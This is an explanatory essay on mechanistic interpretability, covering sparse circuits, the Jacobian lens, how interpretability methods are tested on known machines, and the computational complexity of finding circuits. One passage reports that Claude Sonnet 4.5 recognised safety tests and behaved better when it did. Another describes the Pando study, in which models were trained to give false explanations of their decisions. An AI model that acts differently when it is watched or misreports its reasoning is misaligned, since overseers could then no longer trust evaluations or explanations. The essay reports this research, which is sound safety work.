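Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. A Python list opens with a square bracket, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The network estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the tokens so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one bracket gives 0.1. But two brackets in 50 tokens give only 0.04, so the network should compute a lower depth for a long nested list than for a short simple one. When the researchers tested long nested lists, the network did leave out the second closing bracket. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because it predicted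 behaviour that nobody had been looking for. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method.

These networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary ones. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a network easier to read but worse at predicting text. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights is both easier to read and better at predicting text, but the researchers had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They say it won't be feasible to build leading models this way or to explain existing ones completely.

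The researchers examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They could describe one of these, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set, only roughly. Some units in the more complicated circuits still had several functions.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) tested single weights in networks of this kind. It reports that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights individually, which is not true of ordinary networks. Olah had predicted this would be possible if the features at both ends of a weight made sense.

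Gao and colleagues also tried to link the two kinds of network by training a sparse one alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to write the other type. They call these results preliminary.

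### Words that a model is ready to use

Also in July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for activations that could affect whether a model produces particular words, even if it never produces them. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with a calculation like the one in gradient descent. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer, they work out how a tiny change in *h* would change the activations at the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. They average this over 1,000 texts:

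J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

Multiplying *h* by *J* gives an estimate of the final activations that *h* tends to produce. The researchers then turn this estimate into a score for every token, using the matrix that the model already applies to its final activations. The result is a ranked list of words. *J* is averaged over many texts because a single text would mainly show what the model was about to write there.

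In one test, the model was told to work out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation, while copying a sentence about a painting. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers, it gave the next piece of "crookedly". None of the arithmetic appeared in the model's written text.

In another test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens gave "soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

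They also split the activations for a concept into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6% or 7% of the variation, but when they used it to swap one concept for another, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder scaled up to the same strength.

The researchers compare these representations to a theory of human consciousness, in which the brain broadcasts a small part of its activity so that many processes can use it. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

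The lens mainly finds concepts that fit in one token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The part it can read accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations. When that part is suppressed, the model can still write fluently but struggles with more complicated reasoning, so much of its computation must happen outside it. The lens also shows that "nine" appeared before "seven", but not how the model squared three.

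### Should researchers still try to understand everything?

Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now runs the Google DeepMind team. In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda argued for choosing practical safety problems and measuring progress on them. Introducing an interview with him, the podcast host Robert Wiblin wrote that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

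Google DeepMind gives several reasons why neural networks are hard to understand. Features may be spread across many layers as well as many units. Leading models now write long chains of reasoning and use other software, so their behaviour depends on much more than one pass through the network. Networks also often show self-repair. When researchers switch off one part, other parts take over some of its work, which makes the first part look less important than it was.

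The team's main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers compared just two prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood very little about the rest of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

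That shows partial understanding can be useful, which few people on the other side would deny. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for continuing to pursue full understanding. It compares practical methods to looking for a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see everything at once and notice mistaken assumptions. A fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working in the next model without warning.

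The essay also argues that the field is making progress. In 2022, a well-known explanation of one simple behaviour in a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's sparse networks can do something of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and units. The essay acknowledges that this comparison is not quite fair, because the sparse networks were new ones built to be readable, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests its author can think of.

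Other critics worry about how practical goals affect research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that studies of a network's insides have to compete with methods that ignore those insides, so work survives by scoring well rather than by producing understanding. A reader of the Google DeepMind post commented that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from small practical steps.

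A commenter on the OpenAI researcher's essay suggests that, since nobody can hold every detail of a large model in mind, full understanding might mean being able to answer any particular question about it, given enough time. But the commenter argues that being certain of one answer requires showing that there is "no hidden structure anywhere in the AI" that makes it wrong, which again requires knowing all the details. The commenter once hoped that good estimates could replace proof, but thinks self-repair makes even this difficult.

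Engineers avoid the same problem in ordinary software by isolating parts of a system from each other. In the system with two secret networks, reviewers could ignore millions of lines of Linux because seL4 kept that code away from anything that mattered. An ordinary neural network has no such isolation, since almost any unit may affect almost any answer. Sparse networks come closer to it because most of their connections are missing.

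The two sides disagree less about what to do next than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind doesn't say that ambitious research should stop, and the commenter wants it to continue as one approach among several. Researchers from more than a dozen institutions, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, jointly listed the field's unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

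They disagree about whether understanding small networks will help with large ones. Gao and colleagues hope that the same kinds of circuit appear in networks of every size, so that researchers could study a fully readable model as capable as GPT-3 (2020) to learn what to look for in newer ones. The shared mistake with long lists is some evidence for this, but it comes from small networks and a simple task. Gao and colleagues also consider that more capable models may do complicated things in ways that have no simple description. Better tools would then let people read more of the network but would not shorten the explanation.

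## Do the methods for reading networks work on machines we already understand?

Researchers who read a trained network usually have nothing to check their findings against, because nobody knows beforehand which algorithm it uses. If a unit in the bank's network is active whenever a salary is late, "late salary" is a plausible name for it but may be wrong. To find out how often a method goes wrong, researchers can try it on a machine they already understand. They call the correct account of such a machine the ground truth.

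### From a radio to a processor

The idea of testing research methods on a machine we already understand began as a joke about biologists. In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) complained that his field, the study of programmed cell death, produced about 10,000 papers a year, many of them contradictory or merely descriptive. He imagined biologists repairing a broken radio with their usual methods. They would collect many identical radios, sort the parts by appearance, and remove one part at a time to see when the sound stopped. This could show that the radio needs a certain part, but not what the part does. It would not help if the radio was silent because someone had set an adjustable part wrongly, since no part would be broken. An engineer would instead trace the connections and draw a circuit diagram.

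*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a similar story about scientists who measure the heat that a computer's components give off. They compare 25 working computers with 25 that have a broken disk controller, and find a difference that lets them diagnose the same fault in other machines, but they still can't explain how a computer works.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor whose netlist three people had traced from photographs. They simulated ten seconds each of three games running on it: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, which nobody can do with the cells of a human brain.

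They hoped to arrive at an account like the one engineering students learn. The processor fetches an instruction from memory. A circuit called the decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on and off. Registers hold the numbers in use, one byte each, and the arithmetic logic unit adds or subtracts them. The result goes to a register or to memory, and the processor fetches the next instruction. The parts are made of smaller parts. For example, the arithmetic logic unit contains a byte-wide adder, which consists of one-bit adders, which consist of gates.

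### Disabling one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| all three | 1,560 |
| two | 200 |
| one | 186 |
| none | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, which have nothing to do with any particular game. A neuroscientist might still call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", just as they might conclude that a brain area was responsible for a behaviour if damage to it stopped only that behaviour. If only Donkey Kong, while starting up, added two numbers whose total was too large for one byte, a transistor that handles the overflow would look specific to that game, although any program that did the same addition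 would need it. Many of the 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary probably serve instructions that none of the games used during those few seconds.

### Looking for patterns in the activity

Neuroscientists often describe a brain cell by its tuning curve, a graph of how active it is for different stimuli. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and plotted this against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect the tuning appeared because the games ran different code at different stages, and the screen was brighter at some stages than at others.

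Jonas and Kording also looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs had almost no correlation, yet a model that assumed the transistors switched independently failed badly at predicting how many would switch at the same moment. Recordings from brain cells show the same combination, and neuroscientists often hope to learn from it how the cells interact. The chip produced it with a very simple kind of interaction. When they added up the activity in whole regions of the chip, they also found rhythms like those in brain recordings, though these were by-products of the computation.

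Granger causality is a way of guessing which region influences which. It compares two predictions of a region's activity:

- one from the region's own past;
- one from its own past and the past of a second region.

If the second prediction is better, the second region counts as a "cause" of activity in the first, although the test measures only prediction. The method correctly showed that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But for Donkey Kong, it wrongly showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

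Finally, they used dimensionality reduction, which describes the activity of thousands of parts as a mixture of a few underlying signals. They chose six signals, because six gave the results that were easiest to interpret, and compared them with 25 signals that engineers know to be important. One of the six matched the chip's clock, another matched the clock's opposite phase, and a third showed whether the processor was reading from memory or writing to it. These are important features of the chip, but knowing about them doesn't tell you that the processor can add two numbers, or how it does so.

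The methods found some true things, but the false results looked just like the true ones. Jonas and Kording could tell them apart only because they already knew the answers.

### Was the test fair?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, whereas the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The chip is also far smaller, contains no randomness, and allows any experiment.

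*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* gives a better version of the objection. Engineers deliberately build computers in independent layers. The people who drew the 6502's transistors didn't need to know about Donkey Kong, so it's no surprise that no transistor corresponds to anything in the game. Brains and trained networks instead develop through many small adjustments to parts that all contribute to the behaviour of the whole, which may tie their internal activity more closely to things in the world. Researchers have found single brain cells that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and features in language models that they can turn up or down with predictable results.

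That would explain why the same tools find more in networks than in chips. But the essay offers this as a guess, and it does not claim that finding such features means understanding the network thoroughly. A larger number of findings also does not show how many of them are correct.

The games were also poor experimental tasks, because even starting one uses many different operations. Jonas and Kording concede that they would have learned much more from disabling transistors if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as one addition. They didn't try this because neuroscientists can't make an animal use only one kind of computation. People who study artificial networks don't have this constraint, since they can choose every input.

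Another criticism is that the researchers began without a good hypothesis. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. Jonas and Kording accept this too, and conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their present approach. The same chip supports their conclusion, since anyone who knows some electronics can work out from its netlist why an instruction missing from the manual loads two registers at once.

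### Testing the tools on artificial networks

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposed a test that avoids some of these objections. Artificial units add up weighted inputs, roughly as brain cells do, so the tools' assumptions are more likely to hold. Researchers can also observe and change everything in the network, so if an explanation fails, unrecorded activity can't be the reason.

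She grades each attempt by how far it gets:

1. The method gives no result, or one that nobody can interpret.
2. It gives researchers some intuition, but nothing precise enough to act on.
3. It suggests a specific new experiment.
4. Someone does the experiment, and the prediction comes true.

Her example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in pictures with different kinds of visual noise. A method might separate the network's activity into components for the digit and components for the noise. If that separation is right, removing the noise components should make the network better at recognising digits, which anyone can check. She wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every result, including failures.

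Lindsay prefers to test methods on networks that nobody understands. Researchers who already know the answer may steer towards it without noticing, and then credit the method. Handmade test cases also tend to contain the simple mechanisms that people already expect to find. She thinks it is stronger evidence that a method works if it reveals a mechanism nobody had thought of.

A confirmed prediction is good evidence for an explanation only if the competing explanation predicts a different result. Someone who believed that certain transistors were specific to Donkey Kong could predict that disabling one would stop Donkey Kong and leave Pitfall running, and they would be right every time even though the belief is wrong. One could expose the mistake by writing a new program that does the same addition as Donkey Kong and checking whether disabling the transistor stops it too.

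### Compiling a program into weights

Other researchers have built networks to run an algorithm they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language with two kinds of operation. One kind corresponds to a layer of ordinary units in the transformer, and the other to attention.

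This program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

`is_x = (tokens == "x")`

`frac = aggregate(select(indices, indices, <=), is_x)`

For the text "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second lets each position look at itself and everything before it and take the average, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler works in six steps:

1. It draws a graph showing which variables in the program depend on which others.
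2. It lists every value that each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the length of the text are limited.
3. It replaces each operation with a block of units or an attention head from a library that people designed by hand.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each result is ready before another block needs it.
5. It gives every variable its own place in the activations, which no other variable may use.
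6. It writes the resulting numbers into weight matrices.

The finished network has 14 activations at each position. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac`. A second example sorts a list by counting, for each number, how many others are smaller. In the list 3, 1, 2 the counts are 2, 0 and 1, and each count is how many places from the front that number belongs.

If a method can't find `is_x` in such a network, something is wrong with the method. But these networks are much tidier than trained networks, where features overlap. Lindner and colleagues made theirs less tidy by using gradient descent to compress the activations into fewer numbers. This removed unnecessary features and made the less important ones overlap.

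Anyone who builds such a test can't be sure which algorithm a normally trained network has learned, but a network forced to use a particular algorithm may not resemble a normal one. *InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise, a set of 86 small transformers trained by gradient descent with an objective that pushes each one towards a known circuit. Changing a part of the circuit should have the same effect as changing the matching variable in the program, and changing parts outside the circuit should have no effect.

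Researchers can use the set to compare methods that search for circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter, found the true circuits much more reliably than subnetwork probing. ACDC did about as well as the best version of a method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients. The networks are very small, though, and each does only one thing.

### Hidden rules in a language model

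*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, April 2026) tested methods for reading networks on a real language model, Google's Gemma 2 with two billion weights. The researchers made 720 versions of the model and trained each to follow a different hidden rule. Every version reads ten facts about a situation and answers yes or no, for instance on whether to buy a car. The rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of the facts. One path through such a tree leads to "yes" if human oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

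A third of the models also learned to explain their answers truthfully. Another third learned to give false explanations that named only facts the rule ignored. The rest were not trained to explain their answers. The researchers questioned each model by starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue.

They then gave GPT-5.1 ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the results of one method, and asked it to work out the rule. A second model, GPT-4.1, applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows the percentage of the hidden model's decisions that this predicted correctly:

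| Information besides the ten examples | No training in explaining | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| comparing activations with input tokens | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
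| circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The gradient method calculates how much a small change in each fact would move the model from "no" towards "yes". Relevance patching refines the same idea. The logit lens translates the activations in each layer into words. Most of the figures are uncertain by about two percentage points either way.

Questioning a model worked better than any method that examined its internals when the model's explanations were true. When the explanations were false, relevance patching beat questioning by 5.6 points and circuit tracing beat it by 2.4. Circuit tracing came out ahead only because the false explanations were misleading, and it was hardly better than the ten examples alone.

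Zhong and colleagues also investigated why the methods differed. They used each method to score the importance of each fact, then examined what made the scores vary. Whether the rule used a fact explained more than half of the variation with relevance patching, but about 2% with the logit lens, where nearly half depended on which fact it was. The logit lens therefore showed mostly that the model had read about the car's colour, for example, and very little about whether the colour affected the decision.

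Every method failed on rules with four facts, with accuracy falling to between 57% and 61%. Relevance patching still identified which facts mattered much better than the ten examples alone did. But the tree for such a rule has 15 branching points, and knowing the four facts is not enough to reconstruct them. The researchers also let an AI agent try to improve these methods for about 25 hours. It tested 78 variants and gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

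A simple program that never looked inside the model did about as well as the gradient method. It assumed that the rule was a decision tree, searched for trees that fitted the ten examples, and combined their votes. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% on the three groups. Knowing the form of the answer helped about as much as access to the model's two billion weights, as Jonas and Kording's critics would have expected.

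The test may be unfair to sparse autoencoders, because it used public ones that others had trained on the original Gemma, which had no hidden rule. The test also checks less than one using Tracr would, because Zhong and colleagues know which facts each model uses but don't claim to know how its weights carry out the rule.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to depend on the photographs. A scan covers thousands of spots, and if each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, about 50 in every thousand will be false findings. The usual analysis at the time did not correct for this.

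*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some methods for mapping which parts of a picture matter to a network still produce plausible maps after its weights are replaced with random numbers. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders produce features that seem meaningful even in transformers with random weights.

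Méloux and colleagues replaced all the weights in BERT, an older language model, with random numbers and gave it film reviews. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The probe did better than chance because even an untrained network turns "wonderful" and "awful" into different numbers, and the probe can learn which numbers go with which kind of review. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but does not show that the network uses it.

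They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Suppose a network can reach an answer by two separate routes, each sufficient on its own. One researcher might find a circuit that contains only the first route, while another finds one that contains only the second, and both circuits would give the right answer in every test.

Their first remedy is to run the same method on many random copies of the network. If *B* is the number of copies and *k* of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

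p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A small *p* means the result would be unlikely if training had made no difference. With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 4.8%, just below the customary limit of 5%. A trained network reaches 4.8% only if it beats every copy.

Only some findings hold up when the trained network is compared with random copies. In the film review test, the probe beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When the probe had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. In a third test, on a different model, a probe predicted the location of places from their names, and the last layers clearly beat the random copies.

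Méloux and colleagues call this "a very low bar". It would not have exposed the Donkey Kong transistors, for instance, because a chip with random wiring wouldn't start any game at all, and the real chip's result would look significant. They therefore also suggest treating an explanation as an estimate, like any other in statistics. Researchers would say in advance which questions the explanation has to answer, including what happens when someone changes a unit, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure mistakes. The error of an explanation *e* is then

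L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. If one explanation has a lower error than all the others, it is the best for that purpose. If many are tied, researchers should report that instead of publishing whichever they found first. The proposal is only a sketch, and people would still have to choose the questions. A poor choice, such as asking only whether three games start, would let a poor explanation win.

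### From a known machine to an unknown one

Zhong and colleagues argue that methods which struggle in a simple and favourable setting are unlikely to solve harder problems, and *InterpBench* argues the same about its tiny circuits. This is reasonable if the known machine is easier in every way that matters to the method. The 6502 is smaller than a brain, but its separate layers may make it harder to study with a brain scientist's tools. The failure of those tools on the 6502 is weaker evidence against them than failure on a network that meets their assumptions. But it does show that they can give detailed, convincing results that are wrong, so anyone who uses them on an unknown machine needs further evidence for any finding.

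Success on a known machine also has limits, because someone who plants an algorithm has to think of it first. Asked to write a network that adds modulo 113, most programmers would have it add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. A method could find that program every time and still miss the sines and cosines that a trained network used. Tests with planted algorithms are better at eliminating bad methods than at showing that a good one will recognise something new. To show that, researchers need the kind of result that Lindsay asks for. For example, OpenAI studied a circuit in a sparse network and correctly predicted that the network would leave out a closing bracket in long nested lists.

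## Are neural networks harder to read only because they are large?

A person reading one item a second would need about 6,300 years to read the 200 billion transistors of a large chip and about 32,000 years to read the weights of a neural network with a trillion of them. The network is only five times as large, yet engineers can say what every block of the chip is for, and nobody can do that for the network. Many networks are also smaller than the chips that run them. For example, the 32-billion-weight OLMo model has about a tenth as many weights as NVIDIA's Rubin chip has transistors.

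Comparing the number of transistors with the number of weights may be unfair, because a weight is a number and a transistor is only a switch. Measured in bits, however, the chip can be larger than the network, because its netlist also has to record which wires each transistor connects to. If the chip has 100 billion wires, naming one takes 37 bits, and each transistor has three connections. The full netlist then comes to about 22 trillion bits, while a trillion 16-bit weights come to 16 trillion.

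### Short texts that generate long ones

A chip is easier to read than its size suggests, partly because much of it repeats, like the identical units in Rubin. The fast memory in a processor usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors, so one megabyte takes about 50 million transistors. To read that memory, a person needs only the drawing of one cell and the number of rows and columns.

Chips also have layers of abstraction. Someone who knows that a block adds two numbers can ignore the gates inside it. Each gate also connects to only a few others. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, each unit in an ordinary neural network connects to thousands of others, so it is hard to find a block that a reader could consider on its own.

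The hardware description helps most. An engineer who needs an adder writes `assign sum = a + b;`, and for 64-bit numbers, software turns these 19 characters into hundreds of gates. A reader can tell from that line what the gates are for.

A network also has a text that generates it, consisting of the training code, the data and the seed (a number that determines all the "random" choices in training). Anyone who has these and makes the computer do every calculation in the same order can repeat the training and get the same weights. For a language model, this text is long, since the OLMo data has about 144 tokens for each weight. But for the small network that learned to add modulo 113, the code and the seed would fit on a few pages. That code contains the addition rule, which the researchers needed to check the network's answers, but not the sines and cosines that the network used to add.

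The chip's text leaves things out too. The line `sum = a + b` doesn't specify how to add, and the synthesis program may pick any of several designs, including some that work out the carries in advance instead of passing them from one bit to the next. People wrote those designs into the program, so a reader can look them up. Gradient descent, by contrast, is only a rule for adjusting weights and contains no collection of algorithms.

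*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026), a preprint about removing inputs, gives a more exact reason why a design text helps. It studies a small program that recognises handwritten digits. The program divides each picture into 16 blocks and gives each block one of four values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all the program's answers on 510 test pictures, but 15 were needed to do so on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible pictures.

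Simas didn't have to go through the 4.3 billion pictures, because the program was a decision tree. Each path through the tree ends in one answer and covers a whole group of pictures, so Simas only had to compare the groups. Without that kind of structure, the question becomes much harder. Simas proves that if the program is a compact logic circuit, even checking whether one input is unnecessary is intractable, meaning that no known method can handle every case in a reasonable time as the cases get larger. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Unlike a file of weights, a hardware description gives its reader useful structure.

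### Four hundred weights

Size does not seem to be the main difficulty, because even some very small networks are hard to understand. ARC built its AlgZoo collection, with networks of 8 to 1,408 weights, partly to test how far full understanding can go. Its researchers more or less understand a 32-weight network that finds the second-largest number in a list, but not a 432-weight network for the same task. By contrast, three people read the whole of the 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors, although its netlist is about eight times as large in bits as the 432 weights.

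The smallest network in that family, with 10 weights, shows what ARC's researchers were trying to do. It takes a list of two numbers, or a point on a plane. Its units replace negative numbers with zero, which divides the plane into six regions. Within each region, the network only multiplies and adds. The researchers checked the regions one by one and calculated where the answer would be wrong.

To decide whether this was a full understanding, they measured how much the explanation left to coincidence. If the explanation needs a weight to be positive and it is, that counts as one bit of surprise, like a coin landing heads. If it needs two numbers to be almost equal and they agree to within one part in 2,048, that counts as 11 bits. The whole explanation came to about 40 bits. ARC considers an explanation complete if its total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training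 did to find the weights, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

In the network with 32 weights, some parts nearly mirrored others, so the researchers used one check in place of several. They were less sure that their explanation of this network was complete, but it helped them build a better network by hand. The new network was right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the original.

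This approach fails for the network with 432 weights. Each of its 16 units can be at zero or above zero at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Most of these may never occur, but a list of the rest could still be far longer than the list of weights and would explain very little.

So size matters, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of weights. But this happens in chips too. A 64-bit adder has far too many pairs of inputs to test, yet a reader can work out how it handles all of them because the same rule applies at every bit. ARC's researchers found rules like that for only five of the network's 16 units.

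Readers also have more to explain in a trained network. The 6502 adds correctly every time, so one argument covers every case. The network with 432 weights is wrong 4.7% of the time, and a full explanation by ARC's standard has to account for those errors too.

### Why some models are easier to explain

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, single units and networks with several layers by how hard it is to answer questions about them. Each model takes a list of yes-or-no facts and gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a customer gets a loan.

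| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Single unit | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change in the facts that would reverse it? | easy | easy | intractable |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it? | easy | easy | intractable |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | intractable | easy | intractable |
| How many combinations of the other facts lead to a loan? | easy | intractable | intractable |

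A question is "easy" if the time a computer needs to answer it grows only moderately with the size of the model. The third question is probably even harder for a network than for a tree.

It is easy to find the fewest changes that would reverse a single unit's decision, because each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount. One changes the fact that contributes most to the decision, then the next, until the decision flips. In a network, the effect of one fact can depend on another. For example, under the bank's rule for joint accounts, a signature turns the flag on if the other holder hasn't signed and off if the other holder has. A reader may then have to try many combinations of changes to find the smallest one that reverses the decision.

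Here the difficulty depends on the kind of model as well as its size. Three of the four questions are still easy to answer for a decision tree with a million branches, though a tree that did the same job as a large network might be far too big to build. Depth may matter too. Barceló and colleagues show that, with some limits on the weights and if an unproven assumption holds, the first question is harder to answer for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6. They don't claim that their measure captures everything people mean by "interpretable".

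### Looking for the part that does the work

Most researchers who study the insides of networks ask different questions. They want to find the circuit behind some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, wrote down many exact versions of this task and worked out how hard each one is. Here is one:

- Given: a network, one input, and a number *u*.
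- Find: a set of at most *u* units that gives the network's answer to that input when all the other units are removed, or report that there is no such set.

A network of 50 units has 2⁵⁰ possible sets of units, or about 1.1 quadrillion, because each unit is either in a set or out of it. A computer that tests a million sets a second would need about 36 years to test them all. There are only about 2.1 million sets of exactly five units, which the computer could test in a few seconds. But a network of 10,000 units has about 8 × 10¹⁷ sets of five, and testing those would take about 26,000 years.

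A large number of possibilities does not by itself make a task hard. Fifty names can go in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, and a computer can still alphabetize them instantly. But Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding the circuit is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that people have tried for decades to solve quickly, without success. The task stays hard even if the network's depth or the circuit's size is limited, or if a nearly smallest circuit is good enough. It is probably harder still if the circuit has to work for every possible input.

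Other versions of the problem are easy, such as finding units that are active for one group of inputs and inactive for another. A computer can quickly search the bank's network for a unit that responds to late salaries, but finding the smallest circuit that uses that unit is hard.

Another easy version of the problem is to find a circuit that works and one unit it can't work without. Suppose a network has 50 numbered units and gives the right answer with all of them but not with none of them. The first test uses only units 1 to 25. If they work, the next test uses the first 12, and if they don't, it uses the first 37. About six tests are enough to find a number *k* for which the first *k* units work but the first *k* − 1 do not. Unit *k* is then essential to that circuit, but many of the circuit's other units may be useless.

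Adolfi and colleagues think that popular methods such as ACDC often do only this. That would explain why these methods find interesting circuits that still contain unnecessary parts or stop working on new inputs.

### Circuits that come with a proof

A circuit that works on the examples someone tried may fail on a slightly different one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked for this with software that can prove statements about small networks. They gave a network and a proposed circuit the same picture, then used the software to try to prove that the two outputs would stay close together for every small change to the picture.

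Hadad and colleagues tried this on four sets of pictures. The ordinary method took less than a second on average, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of its circuits passed the test, depending on the set of pictures. The circuits that the software checked at every step all passed and were not much larger, but took 3 to 50 minutes each. The researchers acknowledge that proof software can't yet handle leading models.

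They also point out that "smallest circuit" can mean several things. In their example, six parts each compute a bit from two inputs, *a* and *b*:

1. *b*
2. *a*
3. *a*
4. 1 if exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1
5. the same as part 4
6. always 0

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals *b*.

Parts 1, 2 and 3 form a circuit that gives the right answer. Parts 2 and 3 can be removed together without harm, even though removing any one of the three parts breaks the circuit. Parts 2 and 4 also form a correct circuit, and no smaller selection of them works, but the smallest correct circuit is part 1 alone.

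One explanation of the network, based on part 1, is that it passes *b* straight through. Another, based on parts 2 and 4, is that it works out *b* from *a* and a signal that shows whether *a* and *b* differ. Both explanations predict every output correctly.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of six units

Trained networks have this ambiguity too, on a much larger scale. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three units to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1, the same rule as for joint accounts. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

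They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations that fitted the activations, which made 45,543 in all. Working in the other direction, they began with two ways of writing the rule:

- at least one holder has signed, and not both;
- the first has signed and not the second, or the second and not the first.

Both matched the network. Between them, they fitted its activations in 159 different ways, and when the researchers changed the activations, the output changed as each version predicted.

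Some of this ambiguity may come from describing units only as logic gates. Suppose a unit adds up the signatures, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if we count any activation above zero as "yes", and an AND gate if we count only 2. "It counts signatures" would be a better description than either. But allowing more kinds of description would not remove the duplicates that come from having 85 working circuits.

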